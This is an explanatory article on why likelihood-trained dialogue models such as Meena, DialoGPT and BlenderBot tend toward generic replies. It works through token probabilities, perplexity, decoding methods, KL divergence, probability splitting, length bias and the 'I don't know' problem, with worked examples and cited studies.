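# Why pre-trained dialogue models give coherent but dull replies: likelihood maximisation and human preference

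## How a dialogue model is trained and how it picks a reply

A dialogue model is a language model that produces the next turn of a conversation, given the turns so far. Chatbots and AI assistants run on such models. Developers first train a neural network to predict human-written text, one small piece at a time, using very large collections of web pages or online conversations. This stage, called pre-training, includes no record of which replies people enjoyed. The resulting models' replies usually make sense, but they are often dull.

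*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), the Google paper that introduced the chatbot Meena, gives an example. Someone writes "I love tennis." Two possible replies are "That's nice" and "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" Both make sense, but "That's nice" would also fit dozens of other remarks, while the Federer reply is specific to this conversation. People write both kinds of reply, so a model that predicts human conversation well should be able to produce either. The question is why programs built on such models so often send the dull one.

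Part of the difficulty is that "good reply" can mean several things. A coherent reply makes sense given what came before it. An engaging reply makes the other person want to continue the conversation or come back later. Researchers measure engagement with ratings or behaviour. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018), for example, uses the average number of turns in a session. A safe reply does no harm, and a reply can be fluent and on topic but still unsafe. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) gives an invented example in which a user asks whether to jump down a cliff and the model replies, "I think this is a good idea!"

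A bot can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. They judged none of the trivial bot's replies specific to the conversation, against 39% of DialoGPT's. Engagement is also distinct from specificity. XiaoIce, a Microsoft companion bot designed for long-term engagement, had drawn more than 660 million users by 2018, according to Gao and colleagues. In live chats for the Meena paper, raters found only 45% of its replies sensible and 17% specific. The comparison is somewhat unfair to XiaoIce, since the testers probably had a limited version of it, but these scores are still strikingly low for such a popular bot.

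### The probability of a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 8,000 for Meena and about 50,000 for DialoGPT.

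At each step, the model's only output is a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next, given the text so far. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's running example, a model with a toy vocabulary of four words might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The program calculates the probability of a whole reply, also called the reply's likelihood, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Take "That's nice" as the reply to "I love tennis", and count it as three tokens: "That's", "nice" and a marker for the end of the reply. (Real systems often split "That's" in two.) Suppose the model gives "That's" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "nice" 0.5 after "That's", and the end marker 0.8 after both words. The probability of the reply is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. These figures are invented, but *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun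 and colleagues, 2019) defines the probability of a reply as this kind of product.

Each factor depends on everything before it, so the model can give "nice" a high probability after "That's" and a low one somewhere else. The product also shrinks as the reply grows, because each added token multiplies it by a number no greater than one. Programs therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are −1.609, −0.693 and −0.223, which add up to about −2.53, the log-probability of "That's nice". A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable reply.

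### Training

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model so that it gives the highest possible probability to the replies people actually wrote. In practice the developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on each example. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the Facebook paper behind the chatbot BlenderBot, give it in its usual form:

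$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the reply that a person wrote, with $|y|$ tokens. Token number $t$ of that reply is $y_t$, the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training can change. The loss is the log-probability of the human reply with its sign flipped. If the person answered "That's nice", the loss on that example is 2.53.

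Training goes through the reply one token at a time. At each position, the program feeds the model the real text up to that point, using the person's own words rather than the model's guesses. It reads the probability the model gave to the token the person wrote next, then shifts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. If the probability of "nice" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls from 2.53 to about 2.34. Since the probabilities at each position must add up to one, the extra 0.1 must come from other words that might have followed "That's".

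The examples come from public written conversations. For Meena, Google collected social media threads and treated each message as a reply to up to seven earlier turns, which gave 867 million pairs of context and reply. A thread shows what someone wrote next but not whether the other person was pleased to read it, and the formula has no term for that information.

Vinyals and Le (2015) reported in *A Neural Conversational Model* that their chatbot conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They argued that human communication usually has longer-term aims and relies on exchanging information, and that predicting the next step captures neither.

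Researchers compare models by perplexity, which is the constant *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. For "That's nice" the average loss is 2.53 ÷ 3, or 0.84, and the perplexity is about 2.3. This means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have the minimum, one. Meena's best version reached 10.2 on conversations held back from training.

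Perplexities are comparable only between models tested on the same text with the same vocabulary. Vinyals and Le got a perplexity of 8 on chats from a computer helpdesk and 17 on film subtitles. Much of that difference is probably due to the material, since helpdesk staff ask many of the same questions every day.

### Choosing one reply

A trained dialogue model can assign a probability to any reply, but producing a reply also requires a procedure for choosing words, called decoding. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes picking a word from the model's output as "a separate decision problem". Decoding runs each time the chatbot answers, and an engineer can change the decoding method without retraining the model.

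One way to choose a reply is to send the most probable one, which statisticians call the mode. But a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens allows about 10³⁹ sequences of ten tokens, far too many to score, so programs take shortcuts.

Greedy search picks the most probable token, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks the end marker. It is fast, but it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose that "I", at 0.3, is the most probable first token in a reply to "I love tennis", ahead of "That's" at 0.2. Suppose also that so many words could follow "I" that none has a probability above 0.2. Greedy search starts with "I", so its reply has a probability of at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. It therefore misses the complete reply "That's nice", which has a probability of 0.08.

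Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial replies at once. With a beam of two, the program keeps both "I" and "That's". It extends each with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results, keeps the best two, and repeats. In the example, it finds "That's nice". A wider beam examines more candidates but may still miss the mode. Many systems also adjust the score for length, because the unadjusted product of probabilities favours short replies.

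Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability instead of searching for the most probable reply. After "So long and thanks for", it would pick "all" 44% of the time and "your" 15% of the time. It would reply "That's nice" about 8% of the time. Sampling occasionally picks an improbable token, and a single odd one can spoil a reply. Working systems therefore usually adjust the probabilities before drawing (using temperature) or remove the least likely tokens (using top-k or nucleus sampling). *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) still lists greedy search, sampling and beam search as the common strategies for language models.

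Roller and colleagues warn that two models with the same perplexity can give vastly different results under different decoding methods. The Meena paper compares two ways of decoding answers to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" from the same kind of model. Seven of the ten best replies from beam search were variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love it", and the other three began by asking "Why don't you like the ocean?" Sampling produced, among others, one reply about snorkelling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. It also produced "It's pretty and soothing", so sampling does not guarantee a lively reply.

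The beam search replies scored much higher, from −1.7 to −3.3, than the sampled ones, which scored from −13.0 to −17.9. The paper describes these scores as log-probabilities per token, which looks wrong for the sampled replies because a model that guessed evenly among 8,000 tokens would score about −9. Beam search would still be expected to score higher because, unlike sampling, it looks for probable replies.

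Jurafsky and Martin note that beam search works well in translation, where the source sentence determines most of the output. Open conversation constrains the reply far less, and Aboulalaâ reports that developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026.

### From translation to assistants

Beam search came into chatbots from machine translation. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) trained a statistical translation system on 1.3 million Twitter conversations, treating the opening post as the foreign sentence and the answer as its translation. Beam search then looked for the best-scoring response. Without changes, the system mostly repeated its input. A post about making soup that "smells gorgeous" came back as a post about making soup "and you smell gorgeous!" The researchers had to penalise replies that reused the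 post's words. In 15% of cases, raters preferred the final system's reply to the one a real person had posted. The researchers found responding harder than translating, in part because many responses can suit the same post.

Vinyals and Le replaced the translation system with a single neural network that read the conversation one token at a time, then produced the answer one token at a time. This design, known as sequence-to-sequence, needed very few hand-written rules. They trained one version on 62 million sentences of film subtitles and used greedy search to produce the replies. Many of the answers were apt, but Vinyals and Le acknowledged that they were also short and sometimes unsatisfying. The model replied "i don't know" when asked about the purpose of emotions and "nothing" when asked what it liked to talk about.

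The next systems were much larger. DialoGPT started from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on general web text, and continued training on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters, and BlenderBot, with up to 9.4 billion, followed in 2020. Google trained Meena simply to lower its perplexity. Facebook's team also trained BlenderBot on smaller sets of conversations that displayed personality, knowledge and empathy. When the team asked which bot they would rather talk to, people chose BlenderBot over Meena by 75% to 25%. When asked which sounded more human, they chose BlenderBot by 65% to 35%.

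Today's assistants go through more training, which Jurafsky and Martin describe in four stages. The first is pre-training on web text. The second is instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests with suitable responses. The loss is the same as the one above, so the model is still learning to predict text that someone has supplied. Human preferences are first used in the third stage, preference alignment. The training data pairs a chosen response with a rejected one, and the model learns to produce the chosen kind, often with the help of a reward model that predicts people's ratings. The last stage trains the model to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems.

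## What likelihood training learns from human conversation

Suppose 100 people each reply once to the message "I just got a puppy". Fifty write "That's nice", 30 write "What breed?", 15 write "Dogs smell", and five write "Hide your shoes, mine ate my boots". If a dialogue model trains on all 100 replies, its loss is lowest when it gives each reply, including the rude one, a probability equal to its frequency: 0.5 for "That's nice", 0.3 for "What breed?", 0.15 for "Dogs smell" and 0.05 for the warning about shoes.

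### Why the best model copies the frequencies

The model that copies the frequencies has a loss (the reply's log-probability with its sign flipped) of 0.69 on each "That's nice" and 3.00 on each warning about shoes. Its average loss over all 100 replies is 1.14, which is the entropy of the human replies. Entropy measures how unpredictable people remain to someone who knows all the frequencies, and no model can have a lower average loss on these replies.

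Any other model has a higher average loss. Statisticians call the excess the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the human distribution to the model's. It is the average extra surprise that comes from using the model's probabilities to predict replies that people actually write. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive when they differ. With $p$ for the human distribution of replies $y$ to a context $x$, and $q$ for the model's:

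$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log q(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{entropy of human replies}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The derivation splits $-\log q$ into $-\log p$ plus $\log(p/q)$ and averages each part over the human replies, which gives the entropy and the KL divergence. Training changes only $q$, so it can reduce the KL divergence but cannot reduce the entropy, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) call irreducible in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The same holds for instruction tuning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that instruction tuning's loss has the same optimal solutions as minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the people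 who wrote the example responses.

Here is how three possible models would score on the puppy replies.

| | People (of 100) | Copying model | Overconfident model | Crowd-pleasing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice" | 50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| "What breed?" | 30 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| "Dogs smell" | 15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Hide your shoes, mine ate my boots" | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
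| Average loss | | 1.14 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 1.18 | 0.75 |

The overconfident model has the worst loss of the three. Half the people wrote something other than "That's nice", and its loss on each of their replies is 4.6. So, if anything, likelihood training discourages a model from always giving the most common answer, because a model that gave "Dogs smell" a probability of zero would have an infinite loss. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) criticises the method for giving the model an incentive to put probability on everything in the training data, including low-quality examples. The paper also points out that the loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym.

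### What the loss leaves out

Suppose that puppy owners rate the four replies. "That's nice" pleases 20% of them, "What breed?" 70%, "Dogs smell" 2% and the warning about shoes 90%. These ratings are invented, like the earlier numbers, but any ratings would make the same point because the loss doesn't include them. If every owner came to love "Dogs smell", the losses of all three models would stay the same. Replies sampled from the copying model would please an owner 36% of the time. Replies sampled from the crowd-pleasing model would please an owner 69% of the time, although that model has a considerably worse loss.

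*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) has a compact way to write down what is missing. It defines the distribution that people would want as $p(y \mid A=+)$, the probability of a text given that a human judge approves of it. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid A=+) = \frac{p(y)\;P(A=+\mid y)}{P(A=+)}$$

Likelihood training estimates only $p(y)$, the frequency of a reply. The other factor in the numerator, the chance of approval given the reply, must come from another source. Using both factors changes the order of the puppy replies. "What breed?" gets 59%, "That's nice" 28%, the warning about shoes 13% and "Dogs smell" under 1%.

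Sending the most probable reply does not supply the missing factor. The search looks only at $q$, and the best that $q$ can be is a copy of $p$. In the example it finds "That's nice" every time and pleases 20% of owners, fewer than a random draw would. With other numbers the commonest reply could also be the best liked. The trouble is that nothing in the model's probabilities separates the two cases. (Why the commonest reply is so often a bland one is a separate matter, which depends on how people's replies divide up.)

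*What makes a good conversation?* (2019) gives evidence that the human rate of doing something can be a poor target for a chatbot. It tested 28 versions of a chatbot, each with over 100 crowdworkers who chatted with it for six turns and then rated it. In the human conversations used for training, 28.8% of turns contained a question. The version rated most engaging asked one in 65.7% of its turns, and the version rated the best listener asked one in 48.9%, so the best rate depends on which quality is being rated. A bot that matched the human rate exactly would have asked far fewer questions than either. However, the best rate for a fairly weak bot may not be the best rate for a person, since a question is an easy way to keep a conversation going.

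Copying human writing also limits how good a model can get. If raters compare a perfect imitation with human writing, they should prefer the imitation about half the time. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred a likelihood-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 43% of the time. A model a tenth of the size, further trained on human preferences, won 61% of the time. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, though a larger preference-trained model still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length. For chatbots, Roller and colleagues add that people expect a bot to have more integrity than the average human, so average human behaviour would be the wrong goal even if a model could reach it.

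### How preferences get in anyway

The likelihood of the data seems more relevant to good conversation than the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests in calling it "largely orthogonal" to helpfulness, honesty and safety. Most people who reply to a message try to make sense and usually succeed, so incoherent replies are rare as well as unwelcome. Skobelev and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhang, Yu and others in which annotators tended to favour responses to which an untuned model assigned a higher likelihood, even when the responses were equally correct. Stiennon and colleagues also got their best summaries by always taking the most probable token, though a summary has to match its source, which leaves less room for taste than a reply to "I just got a puppy". Frequency is probably a decent filter against nonsense but a much weaker guide to choosing among replies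 that all make sense.

The model may also learn something about what people value from the text itself, since people write about how things should be as well as how they are. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) asked models for the average value of a quantity, its ideal value, and a sample. The samples often drifted from the average towards the ideal. All three numbers came from the model, so the experiment does not show how far the samples were from real human frequencies. But it is evidence against the simplest account, in which a model's output tracks its own estimate of the average.

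A prompt is a more deliberate way to change which replies are likely, because the frequencies depend on the text before the reply. If the puppy message came in the middle of a conversation between two comedians, the warning about shoes should become more likely. *What makes a good conversation?* built a similar kind of control into training to set how often its bot asked questions. It labelled each training example with a number from 0 to 10, so that about 30% of the replies labelled 3 contained a question, 70% of those labelled 7, and so on. The training objective was still likelihood. After training, changing the number could raise the bot's question rate from 1.4% to 97.7%.

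The distribution therefore already contained livelier conversation, and a label was enough to elicit it. The researchers still had to ask crowdworkers to find out that 7 was the most engaging setting. When they used labels to control how closely a reply related to the previous message, the model learned only a weak connection between the label and the reply's relatedness. Roller and colleagues tried a more ordinary prompt, a two-sentence persona that might include a line about designing video games for a living. It made their bot slightly more engaging, but the difference was not statistically significant.

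The largest effect came from changing the training data. The choice of corpus determines $p$ in the equation above. In its 2020 announcement of BlenderBot, *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot*, Facebook AI warned that a bot that mimics the average conversation will not necessarily learn the traits of the best conversationalists. The team first trained BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it, with the same likelihood loss, on four much smaller sets of conversations written by crowdworkers. In one set, people got to know each other while playing assigned characters. In another, one speaker described an emotional situation and the other responded with empathy. In a third, people discussed a topic using information from Wikipedia.

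The fourth set, Blended Skill Talk, combines the skills from the other three in single conversations. It comes from *Can You Put it All Together* (2020), which examined whether a bot trained on one skill at a time could use several together. To collect it, researchers paired crowdworkers and gave one member of each pair suggested lines from three bots, each trained on one of the other sets. That worker could use or ignore the suggestions. Together, the four sets contain about 460,000 turns, roughly 0.03% of the number of Reddit comments.

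To measure the effect, Roller and colleagues showed raters a conversation between a person and the bot next to one between two people, and asked whom they would rather talk to for a long conversation. Raters chose the 2.7-billion-parameter bot 36% of the time when it was trained only on Reddit, and 49% of the time after fine-tuning. The human conversations were a fairly tough comparison because they were between Google employees, and people who share a workplace have more to say to each other than strangers do. But the bot's conversations were short, and Roller and colleagues expected it to become repetitive over days or weeks. Without a decoding rule that forced longer replies, the fine-tuned model's share fell to 21%.

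The 13-point gain still came from training with no ratings in the loss. People had decided what good conversation looked like, paid others to produce it, and trained the model to copy the result. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), of the chatbot company Chai, made a similar choice in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, where training on novels gave more captivating replies than training on ordinary conversations. The results of this approach depend on the quality of the examples. Whatever corpus the developers choose, the model still learns to match how often different replies appear in it, including the dull ones.

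### Whether trained models reach the ideal

Unlike in the puppy example, most contexts in real training data appear only once, with one reply, so the model has to infer the spread of possible replies from similar conversations. The inferred spread can be too wide or too narrow. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) compared three pre-trained models with the variety of next words that people produce in the same context and found a poor match. It suggests this happens because training data contains few repeated examples.

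In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) make the best direct comparison of human and model replies in dialogue. They took 1,028 short conversations, each with five human-written replies, and drew ten replies to each from DialoGPT with unrestricted sampling. DialoGPT's replies varied somewhat more than people's in wording, grammar and meaning. In one conversation, the last speaker says that they really need to take a business call. All five people wrote something like "Sure! Go ahead", while one of DialoGPT's replies was "You don't need a business call. You need a friend."

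The human replies in that dataset are more varied than ordinary conversation, because the annotators often wrote several each and were told to avoid short generic answers. This should have made it harder for the model to look too varied by comparison, but it still did. A more serious problem is that DialoGPT learned from Reddit, while the dataset contains everyday conversations from elsewhere. Some of the mismatch may reflect a difference between the two groups of people, so a fair test of the ideal would compare a model with its own training data.

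Wu and Farnia (2026) compared the diversity of models' output with that of their training text in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* They used OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data. From the training text they took 20,000 snippets, each with an opening of three to five tokens and a continuation of two to four. The models continued the same openings by greedy search, nucleus sampling (which drops the least likely tokens) and unrestricted sampling. Wu and Farnia measured diversity with a kind of entropy, which they converted into an effective number of distinguishable continuations after allowing for variety in the openings.

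| | Training text | Greedy search | Nucleus sampling | Unrestricted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 219 | 287 | 297 |
| Pythia | 263 | 176 | 232 | 242 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 179 | 230 | 239 |

These scores pool similar openings across the whole sample, so they don't count how many ways a model can continue one opening. Greedy search gives exactly one continuation per opening and still scores around 200. Only the comparison along each row means much. Unrestricted sampling falls 8% to 12% short of the training text, and greedy search falls 31% to 35% short. Drawing from the model's own probabilities therefore removes roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of greedy search's shortfall, so that part is due to decoding and the rest is due to the model.

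The shortfall also appeared with longer texts, in every combination of lengths that Wu and Farnia tried, and in models with up to 7 billion parameters. It was smaller when the opening was longer. When OLMo added 16 tokens, the average shortfall across the three methods fell from 35 with an eight-token opening to 12 with a 32-token one. The tests used general text rather than conversation, and a different similarity measure would give different numbers, so the size of the shortfall for a chatbot is uncertain.

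Giulianelli and colleagues found too much variety, then, and Wu and Farnia too little. Skobelev and colleagues, also in September 2026, offer an explanation for how likelihood training can produce both. They measure variety by collisions: the probability that two independent draws from the same distribution come out the same. If a model's draws collide more often than the target's, the model is too narrow, and if they collide less often, it is too spread out. Write $C(p)$ for the target's collision probability and $R$ for the model's divided by the target's. Averaged over many training runs, at a given context,

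$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\,\text{variance} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b\,\right]$$

where the variance is how much the model's probabilities differ from run to run, and $b$ is the average error in those probabilities. The first two terms can only make a model narrower. To see why, take a target with two equally likely tokens, which collide half the time. If one training run gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives 0.4 and 0.6, the errors cancel on average, but each model's draws collide 52% of the time. The last term can go either way. It is negative when the model puts too little probability on the common tokens, as a barely trained network does, and that makes the model too spread out.

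To test this, they made two artificial languages with known probabilities, in which the next token depends on the previous 16. For each language, they trained 100 small GPT models at each of 100 training-set sizes, 20,000 models in all. For the first language, the models started from random parameters. Their distributions were too spread out with the smallest training sets but too narrow at most sizes. For the second, training started from models that already favoured 32 common tokens. After training on 500 sequences, two samples from a model matched each other about 4.5 times as often as two samples from the language itself. The two set-ups also differed in model size and language, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

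Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence, so the model's variety must approach the human level as the loss approaches its floor. The bound is weak for long replies because the divergence adds up over the tokens, and once the total reaches one, the bound allows any gap. A model can also match human variety without matching how often people give each reply. In the puppy example, two human replies collide 36.5% of the time and two from the crowd-pleasing model collide 37% of the time, though the two distributions give high probability to quite different replies.

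They tested both by fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had a collision rate (how often two answers to the same question match) 1.6 to 2.9 times that of people in the same demographic group. This fits with *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which found that such models picked the same option more than 94% of the time when the prompt called for an even spread. The fourth model started close to the human rate, gave matching answers too often after a little fine-tuning, and then recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human rate on every survey. The answer frequencies also became more accurate. For a typical question, the share of probability on the wrong answers fell from between 32% and 76% to between 6%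 and 11% with all the training data.

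## Why the most probable reply is often a generic one

Suppose 4% of people answer "What did you do at the weekend?" with "Not much", while the other 96% give thousands of specific answers, such as "We took the kids to the zoo" and "I finally fixed the gate", each with a share below 0.1%. If a dialogue model has learned these proportions exactly, a program that always picks the most probable reply outputs "Not much" every time, whereas one that samples from the model outputs it 4% of the time and something specific the rest of the time, as people do.

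The model correctly gives the specific answers together 24 times as much probability as "Not much", but the program has to send one particular sequence of words. Even with only 25 specific answers, all equally likely, "Not much" would be the most probable reply, at 4% against 3.84% for each of the others. With 2,000 equally likely specific answers, a generic reply would need a probability of only about 0.05% to rank first.

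Galetzka and colleagues call a reply generic if it fits many contexts equally well. Such replies mostly avoid having their probability split among variants because they contain so little that could vary. The probability of specific replies is split by content and then again by wording. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google feature that suggested short answers to emails. When an email proposed meeting on Tuesday or Wednesday, the model's ten best replies included "I can do Tuesday.", "I can do Tuesday!" and "How about Tuesday?" as separate entries. In a sample of 10 million replies of up to ten tokens, more than 40% occurred only once. The team found that the model's top suggestions, before any adjustment, tended to be common and unspecific.

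Translations of a sentence vary much less than replies to a message. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses the example "I would add Metropolis to the list." Possible replies praise the film, discuss its director or ask whether it came from a book, while two French translations of the sentence are almost identical.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculate how rare a bad output can be and still end up as the most probable one. They imagine a text with $N$ equally good versions, and training data in which a share $\epsilon$ of the examples contains one of ten bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model ranks a good version first only while

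$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{N} > \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

If a simple sentence has 20 good translations, the most probable translation will be good as long as less than a third of the training examples are bad. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, that share must stay below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, sampling would produce a bad abstract once in a trillion attempts, but picking the most probable abstract would produce a bad one every time. "Not much" is an acceptable reply, but it becomes the most probable one for the same reason. The alternatives are so numerous that each has very little probability.

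### The advantage of short replies

"Not much" is also short, and a reply's probability, which is the product of its token probabilities, shrinks as the reply grows. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token reply has a probability of 0.125 and a twelve-token reply about 0.0002. This is largely the same splitting of probability among different answers, since people's answers could diverge at each added word.

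The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability of a reply by its number of tokens. "Not much" has three tokens, counting the end marker, and a log-probability of −3.22, so its average is −1.07. Suppose one person in 100,000 answers "We drove to the coast and it rained the whole time". This reply has twelve tokens and a log-probability of −11.51, so its average is −0.96, which is now higher than that of "Not much". But length normalisation still favours any reply whose words are easy to predict from the ones before, including stock phrases. Yoshida and colleagues point out that length normalisation also fails against bad outputs of normal length, such as a translation system copying its input.

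Real models may favour short replies even more than the arithmetic requires. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, noticed this in a chat-suggestion model that they had trained on billions of examples. They traced it to training one token at a time, which can teach a model to prefer the right first token without making a long correct reply more probable than a short wrong one. To test this, they invented a language in which the best long sequence had a probability of 0.54 and a one-token sequence had 0.4. A model with no penalty on large parameters learned the right order. With a mild penalty, of the kind developers use to prevent overfitting, the model could no longer rank the long sequence first once it had more than two tokens. Unlimited data and model capacity would remove this error, as they accept, but probability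 would still be split among the many possible replies.

According to *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017), beam search drops the beginnings of longer replies after a few steps and leaves only short ones. A wider beam doesn't necessarily help, since it is also more likely to find short replies that a narrow beam would have missed.

The shortest possible reply is an empty one, in which the model produces the end marker immediately. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search on an English–German translation model and found that the most probable output was empty for more than half the sentences. Ordinary beam search usually missed the empty output, so the system's translations looked better than the ones the model rated most probable.

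Yoshida and colleagues repeated the exercise with LLaMA-7B, Meta's general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, and with two versions fine-tuned to answer requests. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with the original model, 16% with one fine-tuned version (Alpaca) and 7.7% with the other (Guanaco). When LLaMA's most probable response wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a request for a single fact. The fine-tuned models' empty responses were generally to much more open-ended questions, as expected from the splitting argument.

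An empty output can be the most probable one even when its probability is low. For one Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, a translation model assigned the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable twelve-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of about 1 in 15,000. That was higher than for the most probable translations of eight or ten tokens, so longer outputs are not always less probable. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output at a sufficient length, the most probable output was nearly always fluent and relevant.

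### "I don't know" as an answer to everything

The best-known evidence from dialogue comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They trained a sequence-to-sequence model on 20 million pairs of lines from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles, and searched for replies with a beam of 200. In each list below, the first four replies are the model's highest-scoring ones, and the last three are ones the researchers picked by hand from lower in the ranking.

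| "what is your name?" | Score | "How old are you?" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.91 | I don't know. | −0.79 |
| I don't know! | −0.92 | I'm fine. | −1.06 |
| I don't know, sir. | −0.92 | I'm all right. | −1.17 |
| Oh, my god! | −0.97 | I'm not sure. | −1.17 |
| My name is Robert. | −1.55 | Twenty-five. | −1.64 |
| My name is John. | −1.58 | Five. | −1.66 |
| My name's John. | −1.59 | Eight. | −1.71 |

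The usual advantage of short replies cannot explain the ranking, because these scores are average log-probabilities per token and because "Eight." is shorter than "I don't know." On average, a token of "I don't know." was about 2.3 times as probable as a token of "Twenty-five."

Li and colleagues attribute the problem at least partly to the frequency of generic replies and the sparsity of specific ones. The name list shows some of the ways probability is split among specific replies, between Robert and John, and between "My name is John" and "My name's John". "I don't know" could be the most probable reply even though it occurred in only 0.45% of the training sentences, which Li and colleagues consider a high rate for such varied material.

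Splitting only partly explains the generic replies. Few people answer "How old are you?" with "I'm fine", yet this was the model's second choice. The model seems to have partly confused the question with "How are you?" The training data was also poor. Subtitles don't show who is speaking, so the researchers treated each line as a reply to the one before, even when the same character spoke both or the scene had changed.

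Li and colleagues blamed the objective, which favours replies that are probable given the message but ignores how probable the message is given the reply. They took this second probability into account, or penalised replies that are common whatever the message. They did so only when choosing replies from models trained in the ordinary way, and the replies became more varied. Evidently the trained models already gave some probability to better replies. The search method also affected variety. On Twitter conversations, the ordinary model's replies were more varied with greedy search (0.148 distinct word pairs per generated word) than with beam search (0.107).

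### Testing a model against the real reply

Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, turned this kind of comparison into a test called Relative Utterance Quantity. The name refers to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which says that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. For each message, the test compares the model's per-token scores for "I don't know." and for the reply in the data, and counts how often the reply in the data scores higher.

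The researchers used DailyDialog, a set of about 80,000 turns of everyday conversation for learners of English. They trained a baseline model, then searched over training settings for a better one. They also tried removing many generic exchanges from the data, using a method described below. Crowdworkers rated the replies from 1 to 5.

| | Real reply wins (training data) | Real reply wins (unseen data) | Coherence | Interestingness |
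|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.5% | 12.2% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Tuned | 95.3% | 35.7% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data | 37.9% | 15.5% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered data, tuned | 89.2% | 30.7% | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The baseline scored "I don't know." higher than the real reply for 71.5% of the messages in its training data, and tuning cut this to 4.7%. Both models were trained with a slightly modified likelihood loss, so the objective alone does not make a model score "I don't know." higher. Khayrallah and Sedoc conclude that the high score comes from a fault in the model or its data, which developers should fix before they adjust decoding.

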